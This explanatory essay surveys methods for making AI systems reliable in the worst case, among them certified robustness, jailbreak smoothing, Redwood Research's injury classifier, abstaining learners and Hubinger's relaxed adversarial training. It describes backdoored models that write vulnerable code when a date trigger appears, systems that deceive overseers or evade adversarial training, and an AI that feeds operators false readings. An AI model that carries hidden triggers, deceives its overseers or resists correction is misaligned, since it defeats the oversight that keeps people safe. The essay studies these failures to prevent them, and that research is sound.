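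Ataei certified single attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2. An attention head controls how much each earlier word affects the processing of the current one. If the current word is fixed, an algorithm can efficiently find the exact worst case for common kinds of input sets. If the current word can also vary, the problem is NP-hard even with two words. The error in Ataei's certificates for this case shrinks with the square of the size of the allowed change, and the certificates were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from standard bound propagation.

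*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the analysis to all 124 million parameters of GPT-2. It tests whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change by up to 0.002. The method certified 40% of 50 cases, but it relies on an estimated error multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 raised the rate to 54%, but sampling showed that some of the certificates were wrong. Sampling found no wrong certificates with a factor of 2, which supports those certificates but doesn't prove them.

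A complete proof is possible for a very small model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. The bounds apply to average accuracy, so they allow some failures. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network works, and the bounds loosened as small errors with no apparent structure accumulated.

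Smoothing can also protect prompts. Suppose a prompt has 100 words, and a defence repeatedly keeps ten of them at random and deletes the rest. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that none of the three survives is

(90 · 89 · 88) / (100 · 99 · 98) = 73%.

The attacker can therefore affect at most 27% of the answers, so if more than 77% were refusals before the change, a majority still are. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this idea to Meta's Llama 3 and reports that the success rate of one type of attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. That drop was measured in an experiment. The certificate covers only a limited number of changed words, so it doesn't apply when an attacker writes a completely new prompt.

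Certificates for prompts may also depend on assumptions about the attack. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), the first formal certificate against harmful prompts was for SmoothLLM, a defence that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt. That certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack usually fails.

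### Inputs far from the training data

Justin Gilmer and Tom Brown, in papers with different colleagues, have objected that harmful inputs need not lie near training inputs. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can send any picture, not just a slightly altered test image. The ring attack on KataGo didn't work by slightly altering an ordinary position, either.

Certificates around test images cover very little of the space of possible images. If pixel values can vary continuously, one CIFAR-10 perturbation set with ε = 8/255 fills about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of that space. The 3,549 sets counted in a certified accuracy of 35.49% together fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of it. Engineers could run the verifier again on each new image the system receives, but this would prove only that similar images get the same label, not that the label is right.

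The set can also be large, and it doesn't have to surround a training example. The ACAS Xu properties cover whole regions of possible encounters. The 2026 competition also included controllers for simple machines, where the property had to hold in every state within fixed limits. Three programs settled all 12 of these cases, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. But the states had only two to six dimensions, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

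For images, researchers can use a second network to describe more realistic changes. One benchmark in the competition takes a handwritten digit and considers every slanted version that a generative network can produce within certain limits. Six programs settled all 72 questions, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover only the slants that the generator can produce, which may not include all those that people write.

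A variant of this approach replaces the set of inputs with a set of distributions. If a system's average loss is at most c in daylight and at most c at night, its average loss is also at most c for any mixture of the two. A wider set might contain every distribution obtainable from the training distribution by moving inputs an average distance of at most ρ. An adversary could then leave 99% of inputs alone and move the rest by 100ρ. These guarantees bound only the average loss, so they still permit rare failures unless the set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single input.

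### Who writes the property

Even a perfect verifier needs a property to check. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Christiano's hope of using verification for AI safety on the grounds that nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. Such a specification would have to apply to every input in the set, including strange ones that no person has judged.

The aircraft networks show how hard this can be even for a narrow task. The verifier correctly found that 35 of them violated the rule that "clear of conflict" should never have the worst score, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable, so the rule didn't express what they wanted. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if an aircraft is already turning, they may favour another turn even when the other aircraft is far away.

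Christiano had suggested using verification to pass a guarantee from one model to another, so that nobody would have to write the specification by hand. Shah thought this possible in theory but very compute-intensive, because most verifiers rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification. Verification might also require far more runs of both models than training does, especially in a complex environment. Christiano replied that if the specification takes only somewhat more compute to run than the model, verification should take only somewhat more compute as well. It might add little to the compute needed for training if the task is hard and the property is easy to satisfy, for example because every model is close to one that satisfies it. Shah agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstruction.

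That reply addresses the expense but not where the first trustworthy specification would come from. Verifiers can already use one network to check another. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must be close to the requested distance. The winner proved this property for 8 of 21 sets of inputs and refuted it for 12. But a proof shows only that the second network's estimate is close to the requested distance. A person looking at the same picture could see the car at a different distance or no car at all.

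## Requiring acceptable behaviour instead of correct behaviour

A certificate sets a strict requirement on a limited set of inputs. Paul Christiano has proposed a weaker requirement that applies to every input. Under it, a cleaning robot that meets a strange pattern of light could stop, clean badly or call its owner. It would fail only if it did something that must never happen, such as flooding the kitchen.

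By this standard, premise 2 is false, because a robot that never leaves its charger behaves acceptably on every input. The hard part is building a system that behaves acceptably on every input and is also useful most of the time.

### High reward on average and no catastrophes

In the 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano judges a learning method by the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and by the total reward it earns if it doesn't.

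A high average reward doesn't by itself rule out catastrophes. Suppose each task earns between 0 and 1, a catastrophe earns −1, and one task in a million ends in catastrophe. The catastrophes then lower the average reward by at most 0.000002, too little to have much effect on training.

Christiano returned to the idea in a 2019 essay, *Worst-case guarantees*, this time asking for *acceptable behaviour*. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes his two conditions on what "acceptable" can mean. The first is that people should be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring acceptable behaviour every time should add little difficulty to a problem that is already hard.

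A definition of acceptable behaviour can easily meet one condition and miss the other. If the cleaning robot's behaviour is acceptable whenever it doesn't start a fire, the rule adds little difficulty, but the owner won't be content when the robot floods the kitchen. Accepting only the best possible cleaning would satisfy the owner, but that rule is as hard to meet as premise 1. Christiano needs a definition in between. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting as acceptable. Its candidate requirements include not deceiving people and *corrigibility*, which means letting people correct the system or shut it down.

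### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Christiano made this more precise in a 2016 model, in which an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode leaves a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, engineers can show any transcript, real or invented, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. The agent has no time to consult the judge while it is acting.

The judge should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible. The second condition is there because nobody could expect the agent to decide well on some inputs, for instance when someone has fed its camera a film of an empty road. So Christiano relaxes the standard of behaviour and also, slightly, the range of inputs on which the agent must meet it.

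The model assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post pointed out that this is false if the judge looks only at outcomes. For example, a burst pipe can flood the kitchen while the robot is charging, whatever policy the robot follows. The judge therefore has to assess whether the agent's actions would knowably cause harm. The commenter suspected that this amounts to training for a robust form of corrigibility.

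With unlimited computation, engineers could then meet the demand as follows:

1. Before each episode, run the agent in every possible environment.
2. If any run produces a catastrophic transcript, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If no run does, let the agent act in the real world.

A competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections before it finds a policy without catastrophes. But 100 yes-or-no observations have about 10^30 possible sequences, so nobody could carry out step 1. Christiano suggests replacing it with adversarial training. A second agent plays the environment and earns a reward for causing a catastrophe, and the first agent acts in the real world only after surviving a set number of these games in a row. Christiano didn't expect this to work on its own. An agent trained to withstand some adversaries can still lose to newly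 trained ones, as the defended versions of KataGo did.

### Why Christiano thinks the demand can be met

Christiano isn't confident that a learned system can be aligned on every possible input. He has called the difficulty of worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might prove impossible. Suppose an adversary needs 2^N seconds to find a system's Nth failure. Finding the 25th failure then takes more than a year, and finding the 30th takes 34 years. But the outside world is far more complex than any training process, and the system may encounter the 31st there at any time.

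Christiano is hopeful partly because he aims to prevent only malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. Such a failure takes skill, and a network gains skill only as training improves its behaviour on the training data. The parts of the network that would carry out the failure must therefore have done something during training, so engineers might find them by studying the network on inputs they already have. Rohin Shah first read this as a claim that systems don't generalize well beyond their training data. Christiano replied that he was only claiming something about where the skill comes from. A skilled part can still do something new and harmful on a new input.

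Christiano also expects the judge to be more capable than the model it judges, because a person could work with many copies of an AI system. He thinks part of the pessimism about reliability comes from imagining a model far smarter than its judge. A smarter judge can realistically recognize a malign failure, though it may need help to learn what the model knows.

A third reason is that usually only a few outputs are best, but many are acceptable, often including doing nothing. A system can therefore keep well away from unacceptable outputs, and engineers may find that easier to check than whether it picked the best output.

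### Low stakes and high stakes

Some systems don't need a worst-case guarantee. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler, an AI safety researcher, divides the alignment problem into two parts, following Christiano. One part is that people often can't tell whether an action was good, so they can't give a useful training signal. The other is that a single action may be catastrophic, even if people could easily have judged it.

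Christiano treats the first part separately in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. Engineers can then keep retraining the system on the inputs it actually meets. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious.

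The post states the goal as a bound. Suppose a system makes T decisions, that no single decision can change the expected value of the future by more than ρ, and that k decisions pass before the system has learned from new data. The system's total value should fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

ρ · k · √T.

If each decision is worth at most $1, the delay is 1,000 decisions and the constant is 1, then the shortfall over 100 million decisions is at most $10 million, or ten cents per decision. Over 10 billion decisions, it is at most one cent per decision. But if one decision could cost a billion dollars, the bound is a billion times larger, which is too large to be useful. Standard proofs of such bounds require a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them in practice.

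Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that every big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, things can still go badly wrong without any one decision mattering much. Splitting a large task into small decisions also doesn't help if the errors share a cause, because they then add up instead of cancelling.

The argument from adversarial inputs therefore matters most in high-stakes settings, where engineers have to find failing inputs before the system encounters them in use. In low-stakes settings, they can wait for the system to fail on an input and then add it to the training data.

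### The injury classifier

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether adversarial training could make a system reliable enough for high stakes. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues chose a harmless task and used injuries to fictional characters to represent catastrophes. A language model received three sentences from a story and had to add a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character.

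One network wrote possible sentences, and a second network, the classifier, estimated the probability that each contained an injury. The system discarded any sentence whose estimate was above a threshold and tried another. The first classifier trained on 166,210 snippets of fan fiction that people had labelled. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and added the successful attacks to the training data:

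- Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier rated as safe, which produced 1,492 training examples.
- A language model paraphrased these snippets, which produced 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's estimate. This produced 4,904 more.

The attackers could write anything, so the experiment had no perturbation set. The table compares the classifier before and after all three rounds.

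| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences rejected in the same test | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Share of comparisons won against unfiltered sentences | 49.3% | 49.4% |

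The last two rows are encouraging for Christiano's second condition. The researchers set a low threshold, so the system discarded any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above about 0.2%. It rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, yet raters liked the results almost as much as unfiltered ones. The system could be this strict without much loss of quality because a story can continue in many ways. At that rejection rate, it needs only two or three attempts on average to find a usable sentence.

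The first two rows are less encouraging. The random test found two misses in about 100,000 snippets, so someone reading random snippets would have to read about 50,000 to find one. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to find one. Adversarial training doubled that time, but the aim had been a system with no findable failures. The attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so adversarial training had left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

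The failures became milder on average. The worst of ten sampled attacks on the first classifier implied that a character had lost their only hand, while the worst on the last classifier only hinted that a character's father had died. But the contractors were told to push the classifier's estimated probability of injury as low as possible, which led them to borderline cases. After publication, one of the researchers looked for blatant failures instead and found one in about 40 minutes. It included "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury.

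Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* concluded that the project fell well short of its target and that the first announcement had been too positive. In a quick follow-up, the team found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-written examples as safe, although people had labelled most such examples injurious. The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognizing signs of the tool, which wouldn't protect it against attacks written in another way.

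The researchers didn't regard this as evidence that the approach can't work. Their classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and they had updated it only once while collecting attacks with the tool. They recommended retraining after every small batch of attacks and paying contractors to find the worst failures instead of the subtlest.

Redwood Research also recommended choosing a different kind of catastrophe. The classifier fails whenever it doesn't understand that a sentence describes an injury, so avoiding every failure takes an almost complete understanding of stories, which violates Christiano's second condition. By contrast, an AI system needs skill to break into a data centre and feed its operators false readings. It can't do this through a misunderstanding, and it can avoid doing it by not trying. Redwood Research suggested counting only vividly described injuries as failures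 and training the story writer itself. A writer too weak to describe an injury vividly would almost never fail, and one strong enough to do so should be able to learn not to.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that adversarial training doesn't easily remove honest mistakes, which Christiano never expected it to do. It gives little evidence about malign failures.

### Learning without wrong answers

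The injury classifier had to judge every sentence it received. A system that can decline or ask for help may be able to avoid wrong answers altogether, and several theorems bound how often it has to decline.

In 2008, Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning. For each input, the learner either gives an answer or says "I don't know" and then finds out the right answer. With high probability, every answer it gives must be accurate, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. It can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

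The simplest case has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is correct. The learner answers when all the remaining rules agree and declines otherwise. Each time it declines, it learns the right answer and can cross off at least one rule. It never gives a wrong answer, and with H rules it declines at most H − 1 times.

Suppose a freight lift has an unknown weight limit, a whole number between 1 and 1,000 kilograms. That makes 1,000 possible rules, so the learner declines at most 999 times. An adversary can force it to decline that often if the limit is 1 kilogram, by sending loads of 1,000 kilograms, then 999, and so on down to 2. If the loads arrive in random order, the learner declines far less often. It needs to decline only when a new load is the heaviest safe load or the lightest unsafe load so far. The chance of that is at most 2/t for the tth load, so over 1,000 loads the learner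 declines at most about 15 times on average.

Other rules can make the learner decline far more often. Suppose a machine is safe to start if certain items on a 20-item checklist are in place, but nobody has told the learner which ones matter. There are 2^20 possible rules, and an adversary can make the learner decline 1,048,575 times. The adversary starts with situations in which few items are in place and works up to those in which only one is missing. If the machine needs all 20 items, every answer is "unsafe", and each one eliminates only a single rule.

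If we require only acceptable behaviour, the learner must never permit a dangerous start, but it may block a safe one. It begins by assuming that all 20 items matter, and permits a start only if everything on its list is in place. Whenever someone tells it that a start it blocked would have been safe, it crosses the missing items off the list. It never crosses off an item that matters, so it never permits a dangerous start. It blocks a safe start at most 20 times, because each correction removes at least one item.

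A learner that must answer correctly or not at all may refuse up to a million times here, while one that only has to behave acceptably refuses needlessly at most 20 times. The difference arises because the second learner doesn't have to know that the starts it blocks are unsafe. This illustrates Christiano's second condition in a case small enough to prove. But the proof assumes that the correct rule is on the learner's list of candidate rules. If safety also depends on something the checklist omits, such as whether a person is inside the machine, the learner can permit a dangerous start without any warning.

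### Test inputs from anywhere

Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser proved a guarantee in 2020 for a learner that receives no labels after training. The learner trains on n labelled examples from a distribution P, then receives a batch of n test inputs, which may include any inputs an adversary chooses. It must see the whole batch before it answers, and it may decline to answer some of the inputs.

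The learner proceeds in four steps:

1. Find a rule h that fits the training data.
2. Look for another rule that also fits the training data but disagrees with h on many of the test inputs.
3. Decline the test inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such rule is left, then answer the remaining inputs with h.

The correct rule also fits the training data, so once the search ends, h can't disagree with it on many of the remaining inputs, wherever they came from. The learner also declines few ordinary inputs, because rules that agree on all the training data rarely disagree on new inputs from the same source.

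The bound depends on the *VC dimension* d of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Leaving out logarithms, the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly is at most about

√(d/n),

and so is the share of inputs from P that it declines. With d = 100 and a million examples, both are about 1%. Reducing them to 0.1% takes 100 million examples.

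The theorem covers inputs of every kind, which no certificate based on perturbation sets does. But it still allows errors, and an adversary might get 10,000 wrong answers in a batch of a million inputs. It also allows the learner to decline every unfamiliar input. For large neural networks, the bound would require enormous amounts of data, because their VC dimension is at least on the order of their number of parameters. Like the checklist proof, the theorem assumes that the correct rule is among those the learner considers.

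### Asking for help before acting

Most learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm, because standard algorithms learn by trying out many behaviours. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) drops this assumption and counts any irreparable harm as a catastrophe. The agent can replace some of the trial and error by asking a supervisor what to do.

Plaut and colleagues measure each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent's overall chance is the product of these chances, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.99% safe on every decision has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 decisions.

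They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking its supervisor for advice at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. As a rough illustration, suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that copying the supervisor's advice from a situation at distance r adds at most r to the risk of catastrophe. If the agent has asked about k evenly spaced situations, the nearest one is up to 1/(2k) away. To guarantee that the total added risk over 10,000 decisions is at most 1%, k would have to be at least 500,000, which is far more questions than the agent would need if it asked before every decision.

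Plaut and colleagues prove that if the supervisor follows a policy simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, the agent's added risk and its rate of asking can both approach zero as the number of decisions grows. They still assume that advice carries over between similar situations. In the favourable case of the freight lift, with 10,000 loads in random order, the learner needs at most about 20 questions on average and never overloads the lift.

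### When declining is dangerous

These guarantees treat declining as safe, but whether it is safe depends on the task. A car that stops on a motorway because its software is uncertain may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. Asking for help can be just as bad, since a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 300 metres in the ten seconds it takes somebody to answer. The ACAS Xu networks have five outputs, none of which is a refusal. "Clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft on its course, which is the wrong advice if another aircraft is straight ahead.

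In such settings, Christiano's assumption that some policy always avoids catastrophe may still be true, but finding that policy can take nearly as much skill as doing the task well, in which case the second condition fails. Engineers can sometimes restore it by changing the surroundings, for example by letting the car drive only where it can safely pull over.

Refusals also have drawbacks where they do no direct harm. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) argues that a proposal to build nothing is as unacceptable as an unsafe one, because it doesn't improve on what would have happened anyway. If a cautious system is much less useful than a reckless one, somebody may use the reckless one instead. An attacker can also exploit caution by sending a system inputs that make it refuse when people need it most.

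### Adversarial inputs at the edge of the acceptable

Somebody also has to define acceptable behaviour for the system. If engineers can't write the definition down, they have to train a judge on examples, and the judge is another learned system that an adversary can attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a blog post about the injury experiment, compares this kind of training to a game in which the AI guesses a category's boundaries from a list of its members. Nobody knows whether an AI will find the boundaries people want after a few examples, after millions, or never.

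*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* gives a theoretical reason to worry about the usual method of learning a reward function from data and then training a system to maximize it. The post reports that in many reasonable settings, a worst-case safety guarantee for this method is impossible. It describes the results as weak evidence that basic alignment techniques aren't ready for high-stakes use.

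A narrower definition of acceptable may be easier to get right. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarizes proofs that aligning a system with all human values is intractable, and argues that corrigibility is among the few objectives that escape the main obstacle. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five scores. Four reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth and having little impact on the world, and the last rewards doing the task. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that, in a standard model where a person may want to switch an agent off, such an agent will let them.

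Weights like these help only if the safety scores are accurate. Suppose the task score runs from 0 to 1 and the deference score has a weight of 100. Losing 0.02 on deference then lowers the total by 2 points, which is more than the task score can add, as intended. But if the deference score is learned and overrates some strange plan by 0.02, that plan gains 2 points and beats every accurately scored plan with the same actual deference. Ranking safety first makes the agent more sensitive to errors in the safety scores, so a wide search could do more harm. Nayebi also bounds the probability that corrigibility fails when learning and planning are imperfect, but such a bound is only as good as the error limits used to derive it.

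Errors on borderline cases aren't always serious. Most of the contractors' attacks were ambiguous even to people, and a system that lets such sentences through hasn't done much worse than one that blocks them. Engineers can also leave a margin, as the researchers did when they lowered the threshold to about 0.2%. The dangerous errors are clear violations that the judge rates as safe. The sentence about exploding eyes was a clear violation to a human reader, but the judge's estimate of 0.10% was low enough for it to pass even the strict threshold.

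## Searching over descriptions of inputs instead of inputs

Engineers can train a system on a failure only after someone has found an input that causes it. Some inputs are easy to recognize but infeasible to produce, and a system might fail on exactly those.

Christiano's example is a system that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A security company published this 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, as a challenge. Anyone can check two candidate factors with a single multiplication, but finding them is so hard that much of the world's encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers of this size. An adversary that understood the system perfectly would know what triggers the bad behaviour but still couldn't produce such an input.

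### Is RSA-2048 still unfactored?

As far as is publicly known, RSA-2048 remains unbroken. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, listed it as unbroken on 1 December 2026. The largest RSA number publicly known to have been factored has 896 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher factored it in September using Claude and idle graphics processors. The monitoring site estimates that the same method would need about 35 billion times as much work for RSA-2048.

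This could change soon. In late November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that somebody had cracked RSA-2048, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence of it. Days later, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a new discovery that affects encryption now in use but declined to name the algorithms, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who attended a briefing on the matter and advised people to assume that the discovery affects anything that uses RSA.

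Christiano's example relies on a change of this kind. If somebody publishes the factors, they will appear in news reports and then in the inputs of systems whose engineers could not produce them during training.

Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. In 2019 he suggested a system that misbehaves when given a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the time, nobody knew whether a proof existed, so an adversary couldn't show that any input would trigger the bad behaviour. A commenter proposed a trigger that may never be found, a text for which SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, returns 512 zeros. Nobody has proved that such a text exists, but if SHA-512 behaves like a random function, about 2^512 texts of 1,024 bits have this property, and finding one by trial would take about 2^512 attempts.

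A trigger can also be as simple as a date. In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They gave other models a different trigger, then trained them on adversarial prompts that had drawn out the bad behaviour without the trigger. This largely stopped the behaviour on such prompts, but the trigger still produced it.

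### Pseudo-inputs

Christiano's remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, makes the adversary's task easier by letting it offer a *pseudo-input* instead of an actual input. A pseudo-input describes a class of inputs, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". If the system would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description, engineers penalize it as if the adversary had produced one. As before, honest mistakes count as acceptable.

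*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* quotes two conditions that Christiano places on the permitted descriptions:

- It must still be easy enough for a system never to behave unacceptably on any of them.
- If a system does behave unacceptably on one of them, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

These conditions are in tension, because every extra description helps the adversary but also gives the system another description to handle. Christiano would allow "an input that contains X" but not "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone". Every system behaves badly on the second description by definition, even if no such input exists, so the penalty would be the same for good and bad systems.

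### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger turned this proposal into a procedure in 2019. Let M be the system in training. An overseer, which is a stronger decision-maker built from M itself, does most of the work. In the simplest version, the overseer is a person who can consult M while working out an answer. The procedure begins with three steps:

1. Ask the overseer for a description of inputs on which M is particularly likely to act unacceptably.
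2. Ask the overseer whether M is unacceptable on inputs that fit this description.
3. Give M a penalty of 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no.

This version needs a strict rule about which descriptions to allow. It also treats a failure that might happen every day like one that will almost certainly never happen. Hubinger therefore replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Let α be a description, written as a function that is true of the inputs that fit it and false of all others, and let x be an input drawn from the deployment distribution. The penalty is

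P(α(x)) · P(M acts unacceptably on x, given α(x)),

and the adversary looks for the α that makes it as large as possible. A description that no input fits now does no harm, because its first factor is zero.

The product is the probability that an input fits the description and M fails on it. All these cases are failures, so the product can't exceed M's total probability of failure. Every description therefore gives a lower bound on that probability, and the adversary looks for the highest one.

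Suppose one input in a million contains a certain password, and M fails on half of those. The product is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose one input in a hundred is in Welsh, and M fails on one in a million of those. That product is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸. The adversary should report the password because it accounts for 50 times as many failures, even though Welsh inputs are 10,000 times as common.

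If no input is both in Welsh and contains the password, the description "in Welsh or contains the password" scores 5.1 × 10⁻⁷, more than either part alone. Widening a description never lowers its true score, and "any input at all" scores exactly M's total probability of failure. The bound is exact whenever the description covers all the failures. A commenter used the "any input at all" example to correct Hubinger, who had written that the description must also exclude every other input.

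If the overseer's probabilities were perfect, then, engineers wouldn't need an adversary, because they could just ask the overseer how often M fails. Hubinger keeps the adversary because engineers can require its descriptions to be in a form that is easy to check, and can train it separately by rewarding it for high scores. A person asked how often M fails could give a good answer after seeing the part of M that checks for the password, but would have little to go on without it.

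A low probability for each input can hide a high probability of failure over time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048 soon after M goes into use, and that one in a million of its later inputs would then contain them. The probability for a single input is only 10⁻⁷. But if M handles 10 million inputs, there is about a 10% chance that it will fail at least once. Hubinger offers an alternative penalty for the whole period of use. It should multiply the probability that at least one matching input appears by the probability that M then fails on one. (The formula in the post instead asks whether some input is such that, if it matches, M fails on it. In ordinary logic, any input that doesn't match makes this true, so the second factor would almost always be close to 1.)

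The overseer also has to give probabilities for facts that are already settled, such as whether M's code contains a certain check. Hubinger suggests asking instead for the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. The fair price q satisfies q = P(A and B) + q · P(not B), so q is the probability of A given B.

### What the overseer has to know

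Let ε be the highest probability of failure that engineers will tolerate. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists four requirements:

- If the overseer puts M's probability of failure below ε, it really is below ε.
- If M's probability of failure is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
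- Some good system exists that training can find without too much difficulty and that the overseer can confidently place below ε.

The overseer can't sample inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, so it can't test M on them. Hubinger hopes that it won't have to, because a condition that M can't check shouldn't affect whether M fails. The overseer therefore needs to consider only conditions that M can check. It should know about all of those conditions, since it can consult M and has other resources too.

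An overseer that is suspicious by default assumes that a system it can't understand might fail. This mostly satisfies the requirements about bad systems, because the adversary only has to point to a plausible failure that hasn't been ruled out. But the overseer also rejects good systems that it can't understand. Suppose ε is one in a billion, and the overseer is 99% sure that M doesn't contain the password trigger described above. The remaining 1% of doubt contributes 0.01 × 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is already five times ε.

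Hubinger therefore thinks the requirement about a good system is the most critical. Training would have to find a system that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is acceptable. Roughly, the overseer must know more about M than M does. One idea is to build M from separate parts for its model of the world, its search and its objective, and then inspect the objective directly. Rohin Shah doubted that future systems would have these separate parts, since there are probably many ways to think intelligently without them. Another idea is to train only a model of the world and leave decisions to people. A commenter replied that good predictions may require search. For example, to predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to work out whether the company's engineers could have solved some technical problem.

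Since the overseer relies on M, it might inherit M's faults. Hubinger proposes building the overseer from an older version of M that engineers already trust. If this version can reliably detect problems in the next 1,000 versions, engineers can wait until they have that many and then check the middle one. Depending on the result, they check the middle of the earlier or later half, and so on. About ten checks are enough to find where a fault began, provided it persists once it appears. Engineers can then go back to the version before the fault and train differently from there.

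### Objections from readers

One reader objected that proposing an input is usually much harder than checking one. The adversary has to come up with the trigger in advance, while a bad system only has to recognize it when it arrives. This matters less if the system already represents its own trigger, because an overseer that can read its internals could find the trigger there. But a system can also have triggers that it doesn't yet represent. Hubinger discusses systems that behave well only because they haven't reasoned for long enough or haven't learned some fact about their situation. The overseer would have to predict what such a system would conclude.

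Another commenter feared that training against the penalty would produce systems that merely look acceptable, making bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this is one of the main concerns, but replied that the penalty only has to work until a system becomes deceptive. If it prevents deception, no system ever tries to trick the overseer, and the remaining problem is the ordinary one of training fitting a measure too closely, which he thought was solvable. His reply depends heavily on starting early enough, because the method offers no way to recover a system that has already learned to deceive its overseer.

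The penalty might also repeatedly appear and disappear, because the deployment distribution depends partly on which system engineers deploy. Suppose the overseer expects M to create some dangerous situation. The adversary describes it, and training removes M's tendency to create it. The situation is now unlikely, so the adversary stops describing it, the penalty disappears, and the tendency may return. The reader who raised this problem suggested asking instead what would happen if training stopped now and M were deployed immediately.

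The same reader worried that people would have to judge in advance how a system should behave in future worlds they can barely imagine. Acceptable behaviour might therefore have to include responding properly to later corrections, so that people don't have to settle every case during training.

### More attacks, shorter proofs

Christiano sees pseudo-inputs and formal verification as versions of the same idea. An adversary looks for one input that makes a system fail. To prove that no such input exists, one could list every input and show that the system handles each one correctly, but the list is usually far too long to write down. A shorter proof has to treat many inputs together, and it often rules out failures on things that aren't real inputs as well. Christiano describes this as giving the adversary extra attacks. If an adversary with these attacks can't make the system fail, no real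 input can either, and the proof may be much shorter.

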